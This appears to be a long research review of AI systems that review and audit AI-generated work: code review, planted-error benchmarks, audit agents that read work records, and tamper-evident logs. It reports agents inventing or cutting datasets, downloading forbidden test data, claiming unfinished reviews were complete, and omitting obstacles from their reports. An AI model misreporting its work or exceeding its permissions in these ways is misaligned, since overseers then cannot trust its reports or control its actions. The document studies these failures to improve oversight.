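Other researchers have had models review real model errors instead of planted ones. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had each model review its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but not the history, could not run the code, and returned either the draft or a corrected program. The researchers then used hidden tests to check whether the program was right.

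| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts repaired 26 programs and broke 5. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts repaired 3 programs and broke 13, leaving the drafts worse overall than if they had not been reviewed. All the changes to GPT-5.5's drafts, and the damage to Claude's, were statistically significant.

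In the table, most of the benefit of review was available without a second model. GPT-5.5 gained 15 correct programs from reviewing its own drafts in a new session, compared with 21 from Claude's review. Claude writing alone solved 106 problems, two more than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, so a user with access to both models would have done best to let the stronger one write.

The damage to Claude's drafts also depended on the rule that the reviewer's version was final. Under Sion and April's ban on repairs by the reviewer, GPT-5.5 would only have reported its findings. Claude could then have rejected the wrong ones, although nobody has tested whether it would have.

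Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested far more combinations in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models from seven families and nine sets of problems. One model solved a problem and another reviewed the answer, judging it correct or incorrect. They measured the reviewer's value as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If the first model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the reviewer accepts are right, the reviewer's value is 15 percentage points.

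Gains were largest when author and reviewer came from different model families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted. This supports choosing a reviewer that works differently from the author. But part of the difference may come from which models wrote the answers. A strong model has few errors of its own to catch, while the cross-family average includes its reviews of much weaker models. Some reasoning models had also checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of answers from DeepSeek models.

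Cross-model review had its worst result in the newest test, reported in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). Ten coding models each reviewed 2,180 programs, arranged in pairs of one wrong and one correct program by the same author for the same request. Seven of the reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Reviewers told the two programs apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

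The paper measures this with Youden's J, which here is the share of wrong programs rejected minus the share of correct programs rejected. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and one that decides by coin toss scores 0. None of the ten scored above 0.15. The reviewers differed greatly in how often they rejected programs but very little in how well they distinguished wrong programs from correct ones. They might have done better with more information.

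Judging a reviewer by recall alone is risky. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models looked for security flaws in code they had written themselves and flagged 70 of 89 programs (78.7%). An automated prover had already shown that all 89 were vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged every program would have scored 100%. The result still shows that models often object to their own code when asked to look for one kind of flaw.

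### Errors planted in papers by human authors

Other experiments use scientific papers written by people, so no AI reviewer is checking its own work. They show how many errors AI reviewers catch and how often the reviewers miss the same ones, but they cannot show whether a model is lenient towards its own work.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors were drawn from a list of 62 types and included problems with statistics, causal claims and measurement. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. Running the same model three times found no further errors, but pooling all the systems' findings raised the total to 93.

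All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, which would have helped readers rule out selective reporting, and no system noticed. Song's reviewers also had trouble finding missing elements. The model that wrote the work, reviewing it in a fresh session, found 19% of them, compared with 48% of the wrong facts. A reviewer can check a false sentence against the rest of the document, but to notice an absent one it needs some idea of what the document should contain.

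The seven misses are further evidence against independence. If the eleven systems Litvak lists missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates, about 1 in 6,500. Practically none of the 100 errors should then have escaped all eleven.

Pooling also produces many findings to check, which the 93% figure does not reflect. The eleven systems made 3,641 findings on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

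Two larger benchmarks roughly agree about the best systems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best single-model set-up, GPT-5.5 inside a program that reads the paper passage by passage, caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model read the paper in one go. Pooling the results of six models run in that program raised recall to 83.3%, so all six missed about one error in six.

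Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and found that the choice of model mattered most. Given a one-sentence prompt for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions, the figures were 61.3%, 53.3% and 37.3%, so the added detail helped the two weaker reviewers a lot but barely helped the strongest. Two small open models that their developers had trained specifically on reviews caught less than 3%.

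Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, studied the type of error in the retailer's report, where one part of a document contradicts another. The 145 planted errors included a speed-up that differed between the abstract and the results, a conclusion reversed in only one place, and a sentence that misdescribed a figure. The two reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found only 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the text against the figures raised this to 22.2%.

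With the ordinary prompt, Qwen found 1% to 3% of the numerical contradictions, and neither model found any reversed trends. Supplying the figures made detection worse. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

Both models are old and much weaker than those in the other benchmarks, so 12.1% is weak evidence of what a current reviewer would find. The benefit of the checking instruction fits what Zubeldia and colleagues saw with their weaker reviewers. The invented figures matter because a review that discusses a figure leads its reader to think somebody looked at it.

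### What planted errors cannot show

Experimenters choose how hard their planted errors are to find. The models found nearly everything in Litvak's first batch, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, including the deletions. The final score of 71 therefore depends partly on when Litvak stopped making the test harder. Planted errors are better for comparing reviewers on the same test than for predicting what share of real errors a reviewer will catch.

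Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not really wrong, so a perfect reviewer would score below 100% on their test. They also used AI models to write and filter the errors, and warn that this may favour mistakes that other AI models notice easily. Recall on their test would then be higher than on the errors that worry human experts most.

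Precision is harder still to measure. Song's formula counted real but unplanted faults as false alarms. It could also overstate precision, because naming the right line counted as a match even if the reviewer described the wrong problem. To measure false alarms directly, Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review clean copies of the papers. A panel of AI models, using calculations and the cited papers, then judged whether each clear objection was sound. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

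In Song's experiment, by contrast, 65% to 79% of findings matched no planted error. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Zubeldia and colleagues first set aside vague and debatable points. But the gap suggests that some of the findings counted as false alarms in Song's experiment were real faults.

Planted errors also lack the reasoning that leads to real ones. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions after it had written the work, so the original conversation contained no reasoning in favour of them and may even have contained the correct version. In the retailer's case, the conversation was full of support for the wrong figure. Song's comparison of fresh and same-session review therefore leaves out the situation in which a fresh session should help most, and the small difference of 1.5 points may understate its value. Khullar and colleagues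 had models rate their own natural mistakes and found a clear advantage for a new conversation.

Finally, a reviewer's overall score depends on the benchmark's mix of errors. Litvak spread the errors across categories without knowing how common each one is in published papers. A reviewer that catches 90% of wrong numbers and 10% of omissions would have 50% recall on a test with equal numbers of each. If real papers contain nine omissions for every wrong number, it would catch only 18% of their errors. Litvak considered estimating the real mix from what AI reviewers find in ordinary papers, adjusting for how often they miss each type, but notes that this fails for any type that no reviewer ever catches.

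## Experiments on what the reviewer is given to read

Most reviewers in the planted-error experiments read only the finished work. A reviewer can use that to spot a summary that contradicts a table, but not to notice complaints missing from both. Several research groups have measured how much reviewers gain from a work record. Most of these groups used AI systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper.

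### Faults that don't show in the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, studied two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To make sure that neither had met the task in its training data, they invented one: sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". They looked for four faults:

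- Inappropriate benchmark selection: the system tests its method on datasets that make it look good.
- Data leakage: information from the test data gets into the training.
- Metric misuse: the system reports whichever measure of success is most flattering.
- Post hoc selection: the system tries many methods on the test data and reports only the winner.

The researchers added a fifth, dataset fabrication, after both systems cut down the dataset they were given, or made up a new one, without saying so in the papers they wrote. An earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), lists the results run by run. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs, although the researchers had mislabelled so many test items that no sound method should have scored much above 70% or 80%.

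Post hoc selection is the hardest of these to detect from the paper alone. Each system uses an AI model to choose which of its experiments to pursue and report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments and reversed their test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. A paper about the chosen experiment would look normal, because the other four appear only in the logs.

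In the audit, a language model judged whether a project contained a particular fault. It always had the task description, rules for recognising the fault, and the paper. In one of the two settings, it also had the logs and code. Half of the projects contained the fault, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time without the logs and code (F1 of 0.42) and 81.5% of the time with them (F1 of 0.81).

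The 2025 version reported lower accuracy, 51.4% and 74.0%, and did not yet include dataset fabrication. But it shows how often the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged faulty and clean projects.

| Fault | Paper alone: faulty projects flagged | Paper alone: clean projects flagged | With logs and code: faulty projects flagged | With logs and code: clean projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
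| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor flagged faulty and clean projects almost equally often, for a Youden's J of 0.03. Adding the logs and code raised it to 0.48. That is a large improvement, but a journal could not automatically reject every project the auditor flags. If one project in ten had a given fault, auditing 100 projects would produce about 8 correct flags and 27 false alarms.

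The test favours the record to some extent, because Luo and colleagues chose faults that arise while the research is under way. A reviewer could spot a wrong sum in an abstract just as easily without the logs. Benchmark selection and post hoc selection occurred naturally, but the researchers had to insert data leakage and metric misuse. In the 2025 version, they created leakage by changing the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. That leak is probably easier to find than a subtle one, such as repeated tuning against the same test data.

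The auditor also had rules written for exactly the faults in the test, and Luo and colleagues warn that it may not recognise other faults. But it had those rules in both settings, so they can't explain the improvement. The audit doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more, because the auditor received both together. Luo and colleagues conclude that journals and conferences should require both logs and code for research that AI systems carry out on their own.

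### Finding the evidence in the record

A record of a long project can run to millions of lines, so a reviewer also needs a way to find the relevant ones. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed for this. The system works in rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis through a series of queries to specialised agents. After every query, it saves the agents' conversations, the results and the report so far, and it keeps a history of all changes to the code. Separate "audit agents" can then search these files to answer a question or check a claim, without reading the whole record at once. In the set-up used for both experiments below, the audit agents have no tools for editing the record.

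In the first experiment, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on a project to classify variable stars. They had Claude models corrupt 25 of the claims to make the results look better. Some corruptions changed a figure or sample size, while others exaggerated an effect, deleted a caveat or described a validation that never happened. An auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of 25 claims.

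The auditor reached an average F1 of 0.965 with access to the records, but its F1 was 0.268 with the report alone. Missing one corruption and raising one false alarm in each set of 25 would give a score of about 0.965.

The second figure is below the 0.67 that an auditor would have scored by calling all 50 claims misrepresented. The low score means that the auditor flagged very few claims. If at least half of its flags were right, it caught only about four of the 25 corrupted claims. It got no credit for answering "uncertain", which is sensible when there is nothing to check a claim against, but an editor would still have learned almost nothing from the audit.

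Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other systems that had worked on the same stars. Kosmos, another AI research system, produced 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files. A general coding agent, prompted repeatedly to continue, produced one large folder of logs, code, data and figures. With the reports alone, the auditor's F1 was 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Adding the records raised both scores, but neither reached DiscoveryAgent's, and the gap was larger when cheaper models did the auditing.

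In the misses that Queen and colleagues describe, the evidence was in the record but was hard to find or interpret:

- The Kosmos report inflated the coverage of one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary of the dataset merely pointed to another file that contained the true figure.
- The same report reduced the rate of confusion between two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine audits caught it. The true figure was in the output of a notebook and not in the main results table.
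- The coding agent's report no longer warned that the same validation data had served both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.
- The coding agent's report also inflated the scores for rare types of star. Seven of nine audits caught this, and the others had to contend with several summaries that mixed figures from different versions of the model.

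DiscoveryAgent's developers ran this comparison themselves. Each system had its own 50 claims, so some sets may have been easier than others. To check, the developers had AI graders rate the difficulty of each corruption without knowing which system it came from. At the same level of difficulty, the auditor still caught more of DiscoveryAgent's corruptions than the other systems'.

A more basic limit is that the researchers corrupted the claims in the reports after the projects had ended. The records were still correct, so the auditor had to check the reports against them. If an analysis had been wrong from the start, the report would have matched the record.

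An audit agent that can run new code may find that kind of error. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had reported that a certain class of genes was rich in potential drug targets. Well-studied genes tend to have longer database entries, which can make them look like better targets, and the original analysis had not corrected for this. When Queen and colleagues used audit agents to redo the analysis with that correction, only the link with small-molecule drugs remained.

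### Eight researchers and one corrupted paper

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They started with an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations and used language models to propose 75 errors to insert. After removing duplicates and errors that were obvious or impossible to find in the time available, they inserted the remaining 36. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the result. Four, chosen at random, received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the saved records and an audit agent.

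| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Inserted errors found per person, on average | 0.25 of 36 | 3.5 of 36 |

The group with the audit agent did far better, but its members still missed about 90% of the errors on average. As before, real errors that nobody inserted count as false alarms, so the percentages in the table are lower bounds on precision.

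The main weakness of the trial is that the other group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the advantage could have come from having an AI assistant rather than from the records. A third group with an AI assistant but no records would have separated the two explanations. The audits of corrupted claims are better evidence for the value of records, because the same AI auditor worked with and without them. The trial was also very small, with four people per group. Even if every member of one group had outperformed everyone in the other, that would happen by chance once in 35 trials.

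The researchers questioned the audit agent's findings. In one session, the agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that seemed to support the paper. The agent then withdrew the finding as a false alarm because the two numbers measured different things.

An audit agent also used the records to find a serious fault that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent was building its mutation predictor for a public benchmark and had been told not to obtain the test data. The audit agent noticed that DiscoveryAgent was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data and identified the round in which the download happened. A predictor built with access to the answers can score well without being any good, and this can't be detected from the score alone.

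Queen and colleagues restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, restricted access to files and reran the project from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data. Without the saved states, they would have had to discard the whole project or guess how much of it was sound. Kosmos had also retrieved answers for this benchmark from the internet, so they left it out of the comparison.

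### When more context doesn't help

Other experiments suggest that reviewers can do worse with more to read. Song had four models review the same work with and without the request that produced it. Without the request, F1 rose by 4.8 points for the author's model in a fresh session, 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4. Recall rose for all four, by 1.4 to 5.3 points.

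These differences are suggestive at best, because the 4.8-point gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.228) and Song did not test the other three. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if its failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. Song suggests that a reviewer given the request checks whether the work does what the user asked and overlooks faults unrelated to it. This is plausible, but Song did not examine how the reviewers worked.

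The planted errors may also have made the request seem less useful to reviewers than it is. Many of them, such as wrong facts and contradictions, have little to do with what the user asked for. Suppose the retailer had asked for complaints by branch and the model had counted them by product. The report could be accurate and consistent, and a reviewer who had never seen the request would approve it.

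Earlier verdicts are a more worrying kind of context, because a second reviewer who only repeats the first one's verdict adds nothing. Song describes a pilot in which a "worker", a "verifier" and a "director" handled the work in turn. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. However, Song gives no figures for the pilot and explicitly avoids relying on its conclusions.

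Reviewers who see earlier findings don't always agree with them, either. In another of Song's earlier studies, a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms without improving recall.

The way an author presents the work can also sway a reviewer. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments on AI reviewers of scientific papers. Li and colleagues changed the rhetoric of papers without changing their content, and the review scores changed. Jiang and colleagues had AI agents write papers about experiments that never took place, and the AI review systems they tested accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance, so an editor who looked only at the scores would have missed the warnings.

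Code reviewers may face a similar risk, because a pull request normally comes with the author's description of what the change does and why it is safe, but extending the results from papers to code is a guess. A direct test would give reviewers the same faulty change with different descriptions and compare how often they approve it. Claude's ratings were no worse when Khullar and colleagues falsely labelled GPT-5's patches as Claude's own, but a label gives a reviewer much less information than a confident explanation of why a patch is correct.

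### Raw evidence and the author's reasoning

These results can be reconciled if raw evidence helps a reviewer, while the author's reasoning and earlier verdicts anchor the reviewer's judgement. The retailer's case fits this explanation well, since the complaint logs settled the question and the old draft only supported the wrong figure.

The experiments with work records complicate the case for showing reviewers only raw evidence, because those records were full of reasoning. The logs that Luo and colleagues used include the systems' decisions as well as their outputs. DiscoveryAgent's files contain its agents' conversations, critiques from an automated reviewer and running summaries of the findings. The auditors had access to all of this and did much better than auditors with only a report. Queen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the summaries. By contrast, one of the figures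 that auditors often missed in the Kosmos record was in raw notebook output. Limiting auditors to raw evidence would have removed material that may have helped.

But these experiments don't show that giving a reviewer the reasoning is harmless either. Queen and colleagues corrupted the claims after the research was finished, so everything in the record supported the correct version, unlike in the retailer's conversation. Post hoc selection also differs from that conversation, because a log that shows a system choosing an experiment for its test score reveals the fault. None of these audits isolates the most important case for anchoring, where the record contains a plausible argument for a mistake.

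Khullar and colleagues came closer, because their models rated faulty patches more leniently when the review took place in the conversation where the models had written them. But the author and reviewer were the same model. A different model that reads the author's reasoning might be less lenient, or it might accept a well-written argument just as readily.

To settle this, researchers would need to take mistakes that models made naturally and give reviewers four versions: the work alone, the work with raw outputs, the work with the author's reasoning, and the work with both. Until someone does, it makes sense to control the order of reading. The reviewer can read the request and the work first and save its findings, then check them against the raw outputs, and read the author's reasoning last. Sion and April's verifier similarly freezes its first tests before it sees the program. Saving the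 findings at each stage also lets a later reader check whether the reviewer dropped a real error after reading the author's explanation.

### Faults that a simple rule can catch

A reviewer that has the right evidence may still not notice a problem in it. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies this with AI agents that configure computer networks. Each agent controls one router, so no single agent can tell whether a network-wide change has worked. The paper's system, EvidenceNet, collects readings from the routers and decides whether the job is complete.

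The first experiment compared two kinds of record by replaying 45 sequences of commands, 32 of which left the network in the intended state. A checker that saw only the commands and the routers' immediate responses confirmed none of the 32 successes. Given readings taken after the changes, EvidenceNet agreed with an independent evaluator in all 45 cases. A log of what an author did is therefore weak evidence that it worked, just as a developer's note that "the tests were run" doesn't show that they passed.

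The next experiment used 27 sets of readings that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had been substituted or were out of date. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, including nine cases in which the network was broken. Fixed rules that compared the source and age of each reading with the requirements rejected all 27. Adding an AI verifier to those rules made no difference.

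The third test compared AI verifiers with a rule-based checker. Zhang and colleagues started with six sound dossiers of evidence and made four altered copies of each. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, one attributed an output to a command that the task had not specified, one included a reading that a later reading contradicted, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a router. All the defects were visible in the text. The verifiers, running GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times.

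| Reviewer | Sound dossiers accepted | Altered dossiers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier running GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Verifier running GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Rule-based checker | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The checker's perfect score is unsurprising because Zhang and colleagues had written it for these four defects. It would accept a fifth kind. The verifiers' failure is more informative, although stronger models might have done better. The verifiers misjudged whether the evidence was good enough, but they did not misjudge the networks, because all the dossiers came from tasks that had succeeded. The same mistake would matter if the network had failed since the last reading. Using a second model and repeating the assessments did not help, because both verifiers missed every defect.

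If people can define a fault exactly, they should write a program to check for it rather than rely on an AI reviewer's judgement. The retailer could use a short script to recompute every percentage in the summary from the table. It would have caught the stale 28%, and it would apply the same check to the next thousand reports. A program can also look for test items that appear in the training data, the simplest form of data leakage. Post hoc selection is harder to reduce to a rule. A program can count the experiments in the logs and compare the total with the number in the paper, but someone still has to judge whether leaving some out was misleading.

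A reviewer also needs the evidence its rules refer to. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested had detailed rules for each fault, but it was right only 53.7% of the time when it was given just the paper.

AI and human reviewers are more useful for faults that nobody has thought to define. When they find one, a programmer can sometimes turn it into a rule. Queen and colleagues, for example, blocked web addresses after an audit agent found that test data had been downloaded. Other faults are so odd that it is hard to imagine anyone writing a check for them beforehand. In the genetics project, a later audit found that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as a relative of the others. This undermined that round's conclusion.

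## When the written record is itself incomplete or wrong

The auditors of DiscoveryAgent's reports could rely on its records because the experimenters had corrupted only the reports. In ordinary use, the records can also have gaps and false entries. Song found this with the session files for the comparison of fresh-session and same-session review.

### Song's audit of Song's own data

For *Cross-Context Review*, Song had a main AI session launch the reviews and use a script to copy their findings into structured files. That script contained, word for word, 92% of the finding descriptions from the same-session run that Song later dropped.

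The match doesn't prove that the findings were false. The main session would have left the same match whether it pasted in the reviewers' findings faithfully, shortened them, reworded them or made them up. Without the reviewers' original replies, Song could not tell these cases apart.

The doubtful run had the lowest F1 of the three same-session runs, at 19.4%. Removing it raised the same-session average from 24.5% to 27.1% and cut the fresh session's lead from 4.1 points to 1.5, which was no longer significant. The difference between fresh sessions and fresh sessions that also saw the request lost significance too, although none of the data for that comparison had changed. Its p-value rose from 0.043 to 0.057 because Song's correction for multiple comparisons adjusts each p-value according to its rank among the others.

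The first version of the paper had also stated that the four kinds of review ranked in the same order in all three runs. The F1 scores for each run contradict this:

| Review by the author's model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Fresh session, work and request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
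| Same session, second pass | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Fresh sessions with only the work came first in run 1 and in no other.

Song then checked the citations against their sources. The first version had cited Tsui as showing that the blind spot grows from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks get more complex, but Tsui's paper does not contain those figures. The draft had already gone through several fresh-session reviews. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables, and a later one found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 references. The reviews still missed the false ranking and the misattributed figures. To catch them, a reviewer would have needed the scores for each run and a copy of Tsui's paper.

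For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song went through all 900 session files. The 540 files from outside models included raw replies, the name of the requested model, the length of the call and a timestamp. Fourteen of these calls had failed, and the scoring had counted each failure as a review that found nothing. The experiment's code also showed that the paper's first version had mislabelled two set-ups.

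The 360 files from the author's own model contain no raw replies, and in several runs all 30 files share one timestamp, so they can't show when each review took place. Song therefore calls the remaining runs "unverified rather than known to be clean". The 30 pieces of work don't record which model wrote them, so the only evidence for that is in the run logs. Song did publish an exclusion that weakened the original paper's main claim, which is some reassurance.

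### Two histories that leave the same log

A more careful auditor could not have resolved the doubt about Song's run. Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, using an example about email.

Suppose a firm says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent sends emails a and b with approval and logs both. If it also sent email c without approval and left it out of the log, the log would still list only a and b.

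An auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict on both histories, because the log is the same in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Replacing the auditor with a stronger AI model would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on the auditor's skill.

The auditor can tell the histories apart if every external email has to pass through a mail gateway that another team runs and logs. If the agent sent c, the gateway's log will list it. That entry doesn't show whether anyone approved c. To establish that nobody did, the auditor also needs a complete approval log, kept by a writer the agent doesn't control, that contains no approval for c.

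One unapproved email is enough to refute the firm's claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor has to match every email in the gateway's log to an approval and have good reason to believe that no email can bypass the gateway.

Zhao also describes cases in which an auditor might blame the agent too quickly. In one, the approval log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, so an approval that seems to be missing may have been in that log. In another, the agent's log lists three emails and the gateway's lists four, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account. In either case, the auditor should report "undecidable" and name the record that would settle the question, such as the gateway's note of which program sent the email.

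The proof assumes that the independent writer is accurate, which a faulty gateway would not be. It also generously assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them.

Song's doubtful run fits the same pattern. The main session either copied the reviewers' findings or wrote some of them itself, and the files look the same in both cases. If a program outside the main session had saved the reviewers' raw replies, that record would have served the same purpose as the gateway.

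### How often agents misreport their own work

Zhao's emails are invented, so they can't show how often agents leave things out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by asking 12 models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the models' context windows.

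A script used the recorded tool calls to work out which files each agent had touched, leniently counting a file if the agent had seen one line unique to it. An AI judge then compared the result with the agent's report. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In the reports on those incomplete reviews, agents claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of these reports in which the agent claimed completeness or didn't mention the gap ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

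Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files:

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files out, claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files out, didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files out, admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest. The false claims of completeness are more dangerous. These agents were working as reviewers, so their false claims made the review record wrong, and a team relying on that record could release work that the reviewer hadn't fully read.

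The 67.9% comes from tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to demand thorough reading, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. It is therefore not a rate for ordinary work, but misreporting also occurs in everyday use. They cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour (not of the sessions).

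OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Such omissions can be very hard to spot in the finished work, as when the retailer's summary and table both leave out the same complaints.

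Smyth and colleagues suggest training rewards reports that look successful, though they didn't test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and said it had reduced them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

AI agents also read each other's reports. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecks 10 fixes that agents had announced in a shared log and reports that 40% of the code-level entries could not be verified. The sample is tiny, and an unverifiable fix may still be real. But an agent that reads about a fix may drop its own precautions, so one false entry could affect every agent that trusts the log.

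### What each remedy fixes

The simplest remedy for false self-reports is to have a program record the work as it happens. Smyth and colleagues could identify false claims only because their software had saved every tool call. The recording program is usually the harness, the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools, but its record can also leave things out.

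In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn, leaves some tool calls out of its saved records. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, yet all 19 looked complete. Such gaps were rarer elsewhere. Of the 365 unaltered records they checked, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

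Keeping raw outputs lets a later reader check the tidy version against the original, which Song could not do. But a raw output may itself be cut short. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a register of web addresses in which 74 pages came back at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the reading program's limit. The saved copies may therefore contain only the beginning of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the reading finished, what the sample was drawn from, and what was left out and why.

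Storing each number with the command and data that produced it lets anyone recompute it, but rerunning a command also repeats any mistake in it. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested audits on 24 packages of program proofs, 12 of which had defects. The proofs in all 24 passed. In one defective package, a rule skipped the faulty code and supplied the required result. AI auditors found all 12 defects, but they had to ask whether each proof established the right thing, which rerunning the proofs could not show.

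Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones, so nobody can quietly tidy away an earlier mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable even in an ordinary file. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and in a chain each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

A toy version of H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the retailer's log contains 500 complaints for spring, 360 for summer and then the corrected summer count of 410. Starting from 0, the fingerprints are 15, 25 and 78. If someone later changes the 360 to 410 to hide the first count, the fingerprints become 15, 75 and 93. Anyone who noted the 78 can see that the log has changed. Real fingerprints are long enough that nobody can feasibly construct a different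 log with the same fingerprint.

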